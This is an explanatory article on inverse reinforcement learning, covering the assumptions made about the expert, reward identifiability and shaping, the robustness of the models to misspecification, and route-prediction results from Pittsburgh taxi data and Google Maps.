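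The theory of adversarial IRL is weaker. Gleave and Toyer prove that its discriminator follows the MaxEnt gradient in a deterministic environment if f is already the advantage function for some reward and the policy is already optimal for that reward. Neither condition is guaranteed to hold during training. They state that the theorem "does not demonstrate convergence" and offer it as an intuition for why the method often works.

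A good score does not by itself show that a method has learned from the demonstrations, because on some tasks a policy can score well whatever they contain. Many simulated robot tasks end a trial when the robot falls over, and many programs treat the reward after that point as zero. If the network's design forces every reward to be positive, the policy learns to stay upright regardless of the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding that a constant positive reward is enough to produce seemingly competent behaviour in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They recommend comparing algorithms on tasks where every trial has the same length.

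## What does the method assume about the expert, and what if that is wrong?

The neural-network methods replaced the hand-picked features and the exact calculation, but most of them kept the original model of the expert. In that model, the expert acts on a single reward function, knows how the environment works, and chooses better options exponentially more often than worse ones. The methods use these assumptions to infer the reward from behaviour, so errors in the assumptions lead to errors in the inferred reward.

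### What the model takes for granted

The exponential formula makes the frequency of a mistake depend only on how much reward it loses. A driver takes a route that is worse by ten units of reward about 22,000 times less often than the better one. The formula leaves out causes such as tiredness and confusing road signs, so rare blunders have a large effect on the fit. Suppose a driver misses an exit on one trip in a hundred and really loses ten units each time. The model can match that rate only if a miss loses about 4.6 units, since exp(4.6) is about 99, the ratio of trips without a miss to trips with one. The fitted reward then gives the delay less than half the weight that the driver really gives it.

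The method also fits one reward and one temperature to all the demonstrations. If a commuter hurries on weekdays and takes the scenic road on Saturdays, the fitted reward is a compromise that describes neither kind of day. If someone chooses carefully at large junctions and carelessly at small ones, they will appear to hardly care what happens at the small ones.

The method also assumes that the expert knows the true transition probabilities and plans for the whole trip. If a driver wrongly believes that a bridge is closed, the detour counts as evidence that the driver dislikes the bridge. Skalse and Abate (2024) cite a finding by Freedman and colleagues that a mistake about which options the expert had can sometimes be catastrophic for the inference.

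Finally, the analyst has to measure what the expert cares about. If the data leave out the bakery from the earlier examples, which is reached by two left turns, the fit gives left turns too much weight. A car that used this reward in another city would make extra left turns even where they don't lead to a bakery.

### Mistakes, ignorance or hidden preferences

People who use the exponential formula disagree about why the expert seems random. Jaynes held that probabilities describe the observer's ignorance, so the driver may know exactly which road comes next. Others treat the randomness as mistakes. Rawat and Rust, in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the early form of Bayesian IRL in this group, because it values each action as if the expert will make no errors afterward. Economists usually assume that the expert has preferences the observer cannot see.

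In 1987, John Rust built hidden preferences into a model of sequential choice to study when the maintenance manager of a bus company replaced engines. The observer knew each engine's mileage, but the manager knew more. Rust's approach, known as dynamic discrete choice, gives each action a reward of r(s, a) + ε(a), where only the manager sees the shock ε(a). The manager always takes the best action, but the choices look random to the observer.

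Let Q(s, a) be the value of an action without its current shock. Rust assumed that the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, also known as the type 1 extreme value distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ). The manager picks action a if its total is some number x and every other action's total is below x. Adding up over all values of x gives

P(a | s) = ∫ exp(Q(s, a) − x) exp(−e⁻ˣ Σ exp Q(s, b)) dx = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b),

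where the sums run over all available actions b. This is the policy of causal MaxEnt IRL. If the shocks average zero, the expected value of the best action is log Σ exp Q(s, b), so Rust's model also has the same soft Bellman equation. The spread of the shocks plays the part of the temperature.

In causal MaxEnt IRL, the extra 0.69 in the soft value of an even choice between two actions is the entropy of that choice. In Rust's model, it is the average shock of the chosen action, which is positive because the expert picks whichever action is better that day. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own choices. They mention another derivation, which assumes that gathering information about the options takes effort, but it covers only one-off decisions.

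We cannot tell from the choices alone which account is right, because all of them can lead to the same probabilities. The answer still matters to anyone who uses the reward. A self-driving car should leave out a commuter's occasional detours if they are mistakes, but doing so makes the passenger worse off if the detours are for dropping a child at school.

According to Rawat and Rust, economists and IRL researchers also still differ in their goals and computational methods. Economists want to predict how people would respond to an untried policy, such as a cut in Denmark's very high tax on new cars. IRL researchers mostly want machines to do things like driving without being explicitly programmed. Economists tend to solve the decision problem with deterministic methods, while IRL researchers use reinforcement learning.

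Both fields usually assume rational expectations, meaning that the expert's beliefs about what happens next match the true probabilities. Methods that learn from observed transitions without an explicit model make the same assumption implicitly. Rawat and Rust call this assumption potentially dubious. They add that people can hardly be perfect optimisers if the game-playing program AlphaZero beats all of them at chess.

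### Two lanes of the same road

Rust's derivation multiplies the probabilities of the shocks, which is valid only if the shocks are independent. Independence is implausible when options are similar, like the earlier routes that differ only in which side of a square they pass. Suppose a driver uses a tunnel and a bridge equally often, and a new map lists the tunnel's two lanes as separate routes. On a morning when the driver prefers the tunnel, both lanes are more appealing, but the model draws a separate shock for each lane, so the bridge's probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

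Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, argue that this problem is typical of physical movement. A robot arm can follow a continuum of slightly different paths, and some regions contain many more of them than others. Their remedy, LESS, divides each trajectory's exponentiated reward by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) / Σ s(τ, τ′).

Here s(τ, τ′) is the similarity between the features of two trajectories, and the sum includes the trajectory itself. If identical trajectories have a similarity of 1 and the two lanes count as identical, each lane has a crowding of 2 and the bridge has a crowding of 1. The bridge's probability returns to 1/2, and each lane's becomes 1/4. If the lanes have a similarity of 0.8 instead, the bridge's probability is 47 percent. LESS sets the range of similarity automatically from a sample of trajectories, but the analyst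 still chooses which features to compare.

Bobu and colleagues tested this in an online study where 77 participants, after three were excluded for inattention, chose paths around an obstacle on a grid. One group chose between a left path and a right path of equal length, and went left 47.5 percent of the time. Another group had two extra paths on the right, similar to the first. The standard formula predicted that this group would go left 23 percent of the time, and LESS predicted 47.5 percent. The actual share was 41 percent.

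That differs significantly from the standard prediction but not from the LESS prediction. The second group had only 37 people, though, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 57 percent. The study is reasonable evidence against the standard formula, at least for choices among a few paths drawn on a screen, but weaker evidence that LESS corrects it the right way.

### Errors that always point the same way

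People also make errors that do not average out, such as overvaluing immediate rewards or overestimating their control over chance events. When they do, more data can make the inference worse.

Suppose one road gives a driver a reward of 1 at once and then leads into a traffic jam with a reward of −3, while another road gives a reward of 0 throughout. The driver hates jams but looks only one step ahead, and so takes the jam road on 73 percent of mornings. An observer who assumes full planning expects a driver who hates jams to take that road on 12 percent of mornings, and a driver who doesn't mind them to take it on 73 percent. If this observer starts at even odds and sees the driver take the jam road on seven of ten mornings, the observer will conclude, at odds of about 9,000 to 1, that the driver doesn't mind jams, and would have done better to ignore the data. An observer who knew that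 the driver was short-sighted would have stayed at even odds, because a short-sighted driver makes the same choices whether or not they mind jams.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulated people to study how biases affect reward inference. They changed one part of the Bellman equation at a time to produce different biases, such as short-sightedness, optimism and distorted perception of gains and losses. An observer then used Bayes' rule to infer the reward from the simulated behaviour. An observer that modelled a biased person as merely noisy could do worse than one that made no inference at all. An observer that knew the type of bias, but had only a rough idea of its strength, did better than one that assumed noise.

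Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more than a perfectly rational one if the observer has the right model. In 20 small random environments, every bias except the distorted perception of gains and losses had at least one setting that improved the inference. With demonstrations of 30 steps, the most informative simulated people were optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. To show why bias can help, they give the example of a driver whose best manoeuvre is to merge and stay in lane, however much they like speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't, so their behaviour reveals the preference.

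Ordinary noise can help in the same way. If the driver who takes the ring road every morning occasionally lapsed, we could infer how bad a left turn is to them from how often they lapsed.

Chan and colleagues used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true reward, so they could not have checked the inference against it. Each simulated person had a single bias with a known formula. Real people have several biases at once, so it is easier to make the inference worse with a wrong model than to improve it with a correct one.

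### Which errors does each model tolerate?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out mathematically which wrong assumptions are harmless. They suppose that the analyst assumes one rule for how reward leads to behaviour, while the expert follows another. With unlimited data, the analyst finds a reward that would produce the observed behaviour under the assumed rule. The mismatch is harmless if every such reward agrees with the true one. Skalse and Abate use two standards of agreement. The lenient standard requires both rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the strict one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

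| Assumed model | The learned reward has the right optimal policies if the expert | It ranks all policies correctly if the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | takes exactly the optimal actions, including all ties | (no guarantee, even for an optimal expert) |
| Boltzmann-rational | takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | is Boltzmann-rational at any temperature |
| Causal MaxEnt | belongs to a class with no simple description | follows the causal MaxEnt model at any temperature |

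The optimality model is not robust to any misspecification. It infers the reward only from which actions the expert takes, so if these are not exactly the optimal actions, the inferred reward has the wrong optimal policies.

The Boltzmann-rational model is much more robust under the lenient standard. The expert's mistakes need not become exponentially rarer as they lose more reward, and the temperature can differ between junctions, as long as the best action at each junction is still the most common one. Under the strict standard, the model is robust only to a wrong temperature, which multiplies the whole reward by a constant and so does not change the order of the policies.

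Causal MaxEnt IRL lies between the two. It also tolerates a wrong temperature, but it does not assume that the most common action is the best one, because in its model a road that leads to more routes is taken more often. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational driver can take a direct route or a road that later splits into two equally good routes, each better than the direct one by 0.3 units. The driver takes the shared road 57 percent of the time. Under the causal MaxEnt model, a driver with those preferences would take it more often than that, so the method infers that the direct route is better by 0.39 units, which reverses the driver's actual preference.

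This is not a general reason to prefer the Boltzmann-rational model, because that model makes the opposite mistake when the expert follows causal MaxEnt, and the theorems do not measure how often real people make each kind of error. None of the three models (causal MaxEnt, Boltzmann-rational and optimality) is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities.

### How small errors become large ones

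Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, although they had presumed in 2023 that it would. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. For all three standard models, any error in the discount factor, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5.

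The proof relies on reward shaping, a change to the reward that leaves behaviour the same in a given environment. Suppose the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.95 when the expert's is 0.94. Take any reward, add 950 for entering a side road and subtract 1,000 for leaving it one step later. Under the analyst's assumption, the change is worth 950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0, so no amount of data can show whether the expert's reward includes it. At the expert's discount factor, it is worth 950 − 940 = 10, which reverses any preference of less than 10 against the side road. If the error in the discount factor is smaller, the amounts added and subtracted have to be larger to have the same effect.

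Errors in the transition probabilities have a similar effect. Suppose a step to the right on ice is equally likely to end straight ahead, diagonally up or diagonally down. A reward of 1 for each outcome averages 1, as does a reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. On dry ground, where every step goes straight, the first reward favours moving right and the second discourages it.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the preference that the method infers. A driver with a very slight preference for left turns behaves almost exactly like one with a very slight preference for right turns, yet their rewards rank the policies in opposite orders. Excluding very small rewards doesn't help, because reward shaping can make a reward large while the underlying preference remains tiny.

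These are worst-case results, and a single counterexample is enough to break a guarantee. A reward based only on miles and left turns cannot include payments of 950 and 1,000 that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards may avoid some of the problems, as long as the true reward is still allowed. The theorems are most worrying for someone who uses a flexible reward to find out what people want, and less so for someone who only needs to imitate behaviour in the same environment.

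### Can the expert's biases be learned too?

One approach is to build the expert's known biases into the model. Skalse and Abate list versions of IRL for experts who discount the future roughly as people do in experiments and for experts who are sensitive to risk. This requires knowing which biases matter. A more ambitious approach is to learn the biases from data.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), by Shah and colleagues, tested the second idea. They trained a neural network to imitate the expert's planning, mistakes included, and then used it to infer rewards. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network only approximates planning, and replacing an exact planner with it lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained. Shah and colleagues recommended combining data with what researchers already know about human biases.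 Simulations by Chan and colleagues support this, since assuming a roughly correct bias was already an improvement.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) identifies a deeper obstacle. Suppose a driver always avoids toll roads. The driver may dislike tolls and plan well, love tolls but always choose the worst available option, or have no preferences and follow a fixed habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so further observation cannot separate them.

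Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. A minus sign in the planner and another in the reward turn a good planner into a perverse one that behaves the same way, so the absurd explanation is hardly more complicated than the sensible one. The analyst therefore has to make some assumption that does not come from the behaviour.

When researchers already know the reward, they can use an expert's choices to estimate the expert's beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study that did this with professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win, though few everyday activities have such a clear goal. The researchers used the players' choices of where to serve to estimate what the players believed about their chances. They concluded that distorted beliefs explained why the players served less well than they could have.

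### Experts of unequal quality

Another kind of outside information is how good each expert is. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask the analyst to declare a limit εₖ on how far expert k falls short of optimal behaviour. They keep every reward R that satisfies

(best possible total under R) − (expert k's total under R) ≤ εₖ

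for all the experts. The method needs no formula for the experts' mistakes, and each new expert can only narrow the set of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that even a group without a nearly optimal member can be enough to recover a suitable reward, if their behaviour together covers enough situations. To choose one reward from the set, the method takes the one that most favours the experts over a policy known to be poor.

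They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts. In one test, each simulated expert knew a single shortcut and ignored the rest. The score measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the learned reward, so zero was ideal. As the number of experts rose from 1 to 20, the new method's score fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while MaxEnt IRL's barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. Nineteen of the 20 experts walked past each shortcut, and MaxEnt IRL tends to give high rewards to whatever the pooled experts do often.

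MaxEnt IRL did better when some of the experts were good. In a test where each new expert knew one more shortcut than the last, its score fell from 0.594 to 0.330 (lower is better). The new method's score fell from 0.428 to 0.002.

Kim and colleagues found a similar gap with a small language model that had to learn which sequences of arithmetic tools solve a problem. Each of five simulated experts could use only one of the five tools correctly. The learned model rated a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 percent of the time with the new method and 32 percent with MaxEnt IRL, which is worse than guessing.

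The experiments use experts whose errors come from missing knowledge, which suits a method that combines what different people know. The method also depends on the limits the analyst declares for each expert. If the analyst overrates an expert and sets the limit too low, the set can exclude the true reward, and adding more experts will not restore it. Limits that are too high may leave the set too large to be useful. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with high limits and lowering them while checking performance on separate data.

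## How much of the expert's true reward can be recovered?

Even without any of those errors, the analyst can't work out the expert's reward, because many different rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour. This is true even if the expert follows the causal MaxEnt model exactly and the analyst knows the discount factor, the transition probabilities and how often the expert takes each action in each state.

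### What perfect data leave open

The causal model's policy is π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Taking logarithms, substituting the soft Bellman equation for Q and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The analyst knows everything on the right side of the formula except the soft value V. Cao and colleagues proved that any function v of the state can replace it. Substituting v for V in the formula defines a new reward, and adding the discounted next value to this reward gives log π(a | s) + v(s). Exponentiating this sum, adding over the actions and taking the logarithm gives v(s), because the action probabilities add up to one. So v solves the soft Bellman equation for the new reward, and π is the corresponding policy.

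An environment with 10 states and 5 actions has 50 unknown rewards, one for each action in each state. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the expert's policy gives only 40 independent numbers, which leaves one unknown for each state. Cao and colleagues fitted rewards to a perfectly known policy in a random environment of this size, starting the fit from six points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost exactly but differed from the true reward. An expert may take an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and the policy reflects only the sum of the two.

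### Reward shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell had described this kind of ambiguity in 1999, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*. They chose any function Φ of the state and added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory, the additions cancel in pairs:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every trajectory from the same starting state gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the same, and Gleave and Toyer prove that the soft policy does too. Replacing V with another function in the formula above has the same effect as shaping, with the next state's Φ averaged over the possible outcomes.

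Suppose γ is 0.9 and the expert can enter a state B but never leave it. Adding 9 to the reward for entering B and subtracting 1 for every later step spent there doesn't change the expert's behaviour, because the discounted losses, 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, sum to 9 and cancel the bonus. This is shaping with Φ = 10 in B and 0 elsewhere. Since the expert behaves the same way under both rewards, it is impossible to tell from demonstrations which one is the true reward.

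Now suppose that B ends after one step. The altered reward still adds 9 for entering B but subtracts only 0.9, which leaves a false bonus of 8.1. If two routes have the same true reward and only one passes through B, a learner with the altered reward takes that route about 3,300 times as often as the other.

The full shaping formula would avoid this by subtracting 10 for leaving B, since 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. But nobody leaves B in the original environment, so the analyst has no data on that step. Fu and colleagues point out more generally that a shaped reward for states and actions depends on how actions work in the original environment, so it can be misleading when the same actions lead to different states.

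### Strong preferences or careful choices?

The earlier formulas set the temperature to 1. If the temperature is λ, the policy becomes exp((Q − V)/λ), and multiplying both the reward and λ by ten leaves the policy unchanged. A driver who takes the better of two routes on 73 percent of mornings may gain one more unit of reward from it than from the other route and have a temperature of 1, or gain ten more units and have a temperature of 10.

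The data determine the scale of the reward only after the analyst has fixed the temperature, which represents how carefully the expert chooses. Without fixing it, the analyst can still compare how much a driver minds a left turn with how much the same driver minds an extra mile. But the analyst can conclude that one driver minds left turns more than another does only by assuming that both choose equally carefully.

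### Watching the expert somewhere else

Observing the expert in both versions of B would settle the question. If the false bonus were real, the expert would go straight to B when B lasted only one step. A different discount factor would also help. At γ = 0.5, the endless losses in B total only 1 after discounting, so entering B would bring a net gain of 8.

Cao and colleagues prove that two policies for the same reward determine it up to a constant if their environments or discount factors differ enough. In their 10-state environment, using the expert's policies for discount factors of 0.25 and 0.95, rather than for 0.95 alone, cut the errors by about a factor of ten. To use this result, an analyst needs two experts with the same reward, or one whose circumstances change while their preferences stay the same.

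*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for whether two environments differ enough to identify the expert's reward, based on the rank of a matrix built from their transition probabilities. It also proves that the reward cannot be fully recovered when the environments include variables the expert cannot influence, such as the weather. If a commuter has to travel every day, a dislike of rain lowers the total reward for every route equally, so it doesn't affect the choice of route in any city.

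Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that passing the rank test is not enough when data are limited. In their example, an expert prefers one of two states. In one environment, actions have no effect on where the expert goes next, and in the other they have almost none. The two environments pass the test together however small that effect is, but the expert acts nearly at random in both, so a reward with the opposite sign fits almost as well as the true one.

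The mistake becomes serious in a third environment, where one action leaves the good state and the other stays in it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expert would leave 34 percent of the time under the true reward, but a learner with the reversed reward leaves 64 percent of the time. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the pass-or-fail test with a measure of how different the environments are. If they are different enough and the learned reward fits both experts closely enough, it works nearly as well as the true one in any environment. With a single expert, they can guarantee this only for small changes to the original environment.

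*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives error bounds for limited data from one environment, but the bounds apply only to one reward chosen from those that fit the policy.

### Deadlines, simpler rewards and a fixed zero

A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second environment. With one step left, an expert could collect the 9 for entering B without incurring the penalty for time spent there, so the false bonus would show up in choices made just before the deadline. Kuno Kim and colleagues used this idea in their 2021 paper, *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. According to Cao and colleagues, the result covers deterministic environments with a fixed number of steps and a reward that doesn't change over time.

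The expert must also be able to reach every state, and the environment must not force them through a fixed cycle. A checkerboard where every move goes to a neighbouring square fails the second condition. All paths of the same length from the same square alternate between black and white in the same way, so a bonus for white squares adds the same amount to each path. Letting the expert wait on a square breaks this pattern. If the expert can wait at the start and every state is within d steps of the start, a deadline of d + 1 steps is enough. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random outcomes when the expert has enough distinct actions.

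Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the current state. Shaping then has to change the reward by the same amount for every action in a state, which is possible only if all those actions lead to the same average Φ. This rules out the false bonus if a junction offers a choice between B and another road, but not if a corridor leads only to B, because the analyst can then add 9 to the corridor's reward.

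Assuming that the reward depends only on the state rules out a dislike of left turns, unless the state records the last turn. But the analyst can check this assumption. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward exists only if a certain set of equations has a solution, and with 10 states and 5 actions there are far more equations than unknowns.

Economists often fix the reward of one action, such as doing nothing, at zero in every state. They call this a normalisation. If a₀ is that action, the formula for the reward becomes

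v(s) = −log π(a₀ | s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a₀) v(s′).

This gives one linear equation for each state, and with γ below 1 the equations have a single solution, which determines every other reward. But setting these rewards to zero is an assumption about the expert. Suppose the true reward is −1 for each step spent waiting in B and 0 for entering it. If the analyst sets the reward for waiting to zero, the fit gives entering B a reward of −9 instead. Both rewards predict the same behaviour while B is permanent. If B ends after one step, the true discounted reward for going there is −0.9, but the normalised reward is still −9.

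### Does adversarial IRL find rewards that transfer?

Adversarial IRL learns one function, g, for the reward and another, h, for the shaping. Fu and colleagues prove that g can equal the true reward up to a constant. The proof assumes that the true reward and g depend only on the state, that each action in a given state has only one possible outcome, and that training reaches the best possible solution. It also assumes decomposability, which means that chains of linked states connect all the states. Two states are linked if the expert could reach either in one step from the same state.

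The checkerboard also fails this condition, because every square one step from a white square is black. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard simulated robot tasks meet it.

Fu and colleagues tested transfer by learning a reward in one environment and using it to train a new policy in another. In small random environments with 16 states, the state-only version of their method, whose reward depended only on the state, recovered the true reward. When the reward could also depend on the action, the method learned a shaped reward, and its policy in a changed environment was only slightly better than random. In a maze where they moved a wall between training and testing, only the state-only version consistently reached the goal.

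A harder test used Ant, the four-legged robot. The researchers learned a reward from demonstrations of normal running, then shrank and disabled two of the robot's legs and trained it again using that reward.

| What the researchers used on the disabled robot | Score |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| State-only reward from adversarial IRL | 130.3 |
| State-only reward from a discriminator on whole trajectories | −43.4 |
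| Policy that GAIL had learned on the normal robot | −58.8 |

With the reward from adversarial IRL, the robot turned to face forwards and crawled on its two remaining legs, a way of moving that no demonstration had shown and that copying the old policy could not have produced. Still, the robot scored only 41 percent of what it achieved with the true reward, so the learned reward was useful but not a full substitute.

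Later work found problems with both the theorem and the practice. Cao and colleagues noted that, on some readings, decomposability is not sufficient. In a world with only one action, every state may be linked to every other, but the expert never makes a choice, so watching them reveals nothing about the reward. For random outcomes, Cao and colleagues fixed the condition by also requiring as many actions with distinct effects as there are possible next states.

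Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give another counterexample, in which a middle state leads at random to one of two dead ends. They propose a different condition on the transition probabilities under the expert's policy, which amounts to requiring that the expert can end up permanently in only one group of states. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that this condition holds naturally in large environments. But it is not enough by itself, because the world with one action can also satisfy it. The condition averages over the expert's actions, so it ignores whether different actions have different effects.

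Several teams had reported that rewards learned by adversarial IRL transferred poorly when they replaced the original training algorithm with soft actor-critic, a more efficient one that rewards randomness. Zhang and colleagues found that this change improved imitation but made the learned reward worse. They got better results by learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation, without the bonus for randomness, and using soft actor-critic only in the new environment. In five transfer tests with mazes and altered robots, this combination performed nearly as well as training on the true reward. Their explanation assumes that the expert plans without a bonus for randomness, so the poor transfer may come partly from a mismatch between the expert and the learner's model. The results suggest that adversarial IRL can produce transferable rewards in simple simulated tasks, but success depends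 on training choices that the original theorem does not cover.

### Imitation, prediction and motives

How much the ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and Abate note that imitation doesn't require the true reward, and in the original environment every reward that fits the policy perfectly produces the same behaviour.

Shaping also leaves some predictions about changed circumstances unaffected. If a city adds a toll and the analyst knows how much it lowers the driver's reward, the true reward and a shaped version predict the same response, because they still differ only by shaping. The predictions also agree after a bridge closure that only removes an option, because the shaping still cancels along the remaining roads. Observing the driver after the closure therefore doesn't help distinguish the two rewards.

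Predictions become unreliable when actions lead to new places, as when B ends after one step or the driver moves to another city. In the invented city, adding 1 to the weights for both miles and left turns leaves every prediction the same. Suppose another city offers a choice between eight miles with no left turns and four miles with two. There, the same change raises the longer route's reward by two units more than the shorter route's, which multiplies the longer route's odds by 7.4. Recording a few trips in the second city would resolve the ambiguity, because adding 1 to both weights changes the predictions there.

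The ambiguity is most harmful to someone who wants to know the expert's motives, even if the environment never changes. An expert who avoids B may dislike being there, with a penalty of 1 per step, or may object only to entering, with a single penalty of 9. Someone who wanted to make B more acceptable would need to know which explanation is right, because making B more comfortable would help only in the first case. They could ask the expert or observe what the expert does when a visit to B would be short.

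## How well does it predict the routes people take?

The ambiguity in the reward matters little for predicting routes on an unchanged road network, which is the task Ziebart and colleagues designed MaxEnt IRL for.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" uses GPS records collected from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The researchers matched the records to a map of about 300,000 road segments and divided them into roughly 13,000 trips, treating a long stop as the end of a trip. They discarded about 30 percent of the trips as too short, too noisy or too full of loops, then trained the model on a fifth of the rest and tested it on the other 7,403.

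The 22 features measure a route's miles by road type, speed category and number of lanes, and how often it goes straight or makes each kind of turn. The model uses the same weights for all drivers and destinations.

Each model received the start and end of a test trip and predicted a route. Ziebart and colleagues measured how much of the distance matched the driver's real route, and how many predictions matched at least 90 percent of it. For models that produce probabilities, they also compared the average log probability of real routes.

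| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | none |
| Boltzmann-rational, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Boltzmann-rational, best route under its weights | 77.7% | 50.8% | none |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

MaxEnt IRL came first on every measure, by margins that were small but statistically significant at the 1 percent level. Always taking the fastest route, which involves no learning from the drivers, came within 6.4 points of it on distance. MaxEnt IRL's lead over the Boltzmann-rational model was 1.5 points, or about 0.15 miles of a ten-mile trip.

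The gap in log probability matters more. If the logarithms are natural ones, MaxEnt IRL gave a typical real route about 2.9 times as much probability as the Boltzmann-rational model did. This helps estimate the chance that a driver will pass a particular accident. However, the comparison may overstate MaxEnt IRL's advantage, because Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to a restricted set of reasonably good routes. A model that divides its probability among fewer routes can give each one more, and they do not say whether they restricted the Boltzmann-rational model in the same way.

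Some of the remaining error comes from real differences between people and occasions. For *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places. No more than eight students chose the same route in any of six situations, such as rush hour or after snow. Only six students kept to one route across all the situations.

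The same paper therefore added features for the time of day, the day of the week and live reports of accidents, congestion and closures, as well as a separate feature for every road segment. With these features, and with 80 percent of the trips used for training instead of 20, the model matched 82.6 percent of the distance. The fastest route matched 72.5 percent, almost the same as before.

The route results do not separate the effect of the new features from that of the extra data, but a test on 55,725 turns helps to separate them. The model predicted 91.0 percent of turns correctly without information about time and traffic, and 93.2 percent with it. The best model based on how often drivers had made each turn before predicted 86.2 percent correctly.

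### Where is the driver going?

The same model can infer a destination from part of a trip. If a driver has gone from A to B, Bayes' rule gives

P(destination | route so far) ∝ P(destination) × Z(B to destination) / Z(A to destination),

where each Z is the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all routes between the two places. The reward for the stretch already driven is the same for every destination, so it cancels. The ratio is large when the driver has made good progress towards a destination and small when the route so far would be a poor way to get there.

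Suppose log Z from the start is −5 for both the airport and the hospital. A few turns later, it is −4 for the airport and −6 for the hospital. The route so far has multiplied the odds of the airport over the hospital by e², or about 7.4. If the driver visits the hospital ten times as often as the airport, the hospital is still the more likely destination, at odds of about 1.4 to 1.

In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues tested this on 1,881 trips without giving the model the fraction of each trip completed. They compared it with a Markov model, which uses the frequencies of past turns, and with their version of Predestination, an earlier system that assumes drivers take efficient routes across a grid. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual destinations.

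| Model | 10% of trip seen | 40% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov model, 10-by-10 grid | 9.3 km | 7.9 km | 7.6 km | 6.7 km |
| Predestination, 80-by-80 grid | 8.7 km | 5.3 km | 4.5 km | 3.7 km |
| MaxEnt IRL | 6.7 km | 5.0 km | 4.7 km | 3.3 km |

MaxEnt IRL helped most near the start of a trip, although a coarser grid reduced Predestination's error at the first measurement to 7.7 km. Later in the trip, the two methods predicted about equally well. These figures use the probability-weighted average of the possible locations. Choosing the single most likely destination instead gave MaxEnt IRL an error of 11.2 km after a tenth of the trip.

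The late predictions are less impressive than they look. The recorded trips averaged roughly 12 km, so a taxi that had completed 90 percent of a trip usually had little more than a kilometre left. Guessing that it was about to stop would probably have been more accurate than the model's prediction. But taxi drivers visit far more places than most people, and Ziebart and colleagues expected ordinary drivers' destinations to be much easier to predict.

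### Fitting the world's roads

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) applied the approach to a road network with 200 million states. It used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation, all from people using the app's navigation. The largest reward model had 360 million parameters, nearly all of them separate weights for individual road segments.

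To make this manageable, they divided the map into regions and trained a separate reward model for each in parallel. The models predicted less well outside their own regions, which suggests they had learned local preferences or quirks of the data.

Barnes and colleagues also gave the backward pass a better starting point. Z usually starts at zero everywhere except the destination, so the pass needs many sweeps before distant roads receive any value. They instead started each state with the exponentiated reward of its best route to the destination, which a standard shortest-path search finds quickly. That route is one term in the sum that defines Z, so the starting value is too low but closer to the true value than zero is. Training became 16 percent faster with no loss of accuracy.

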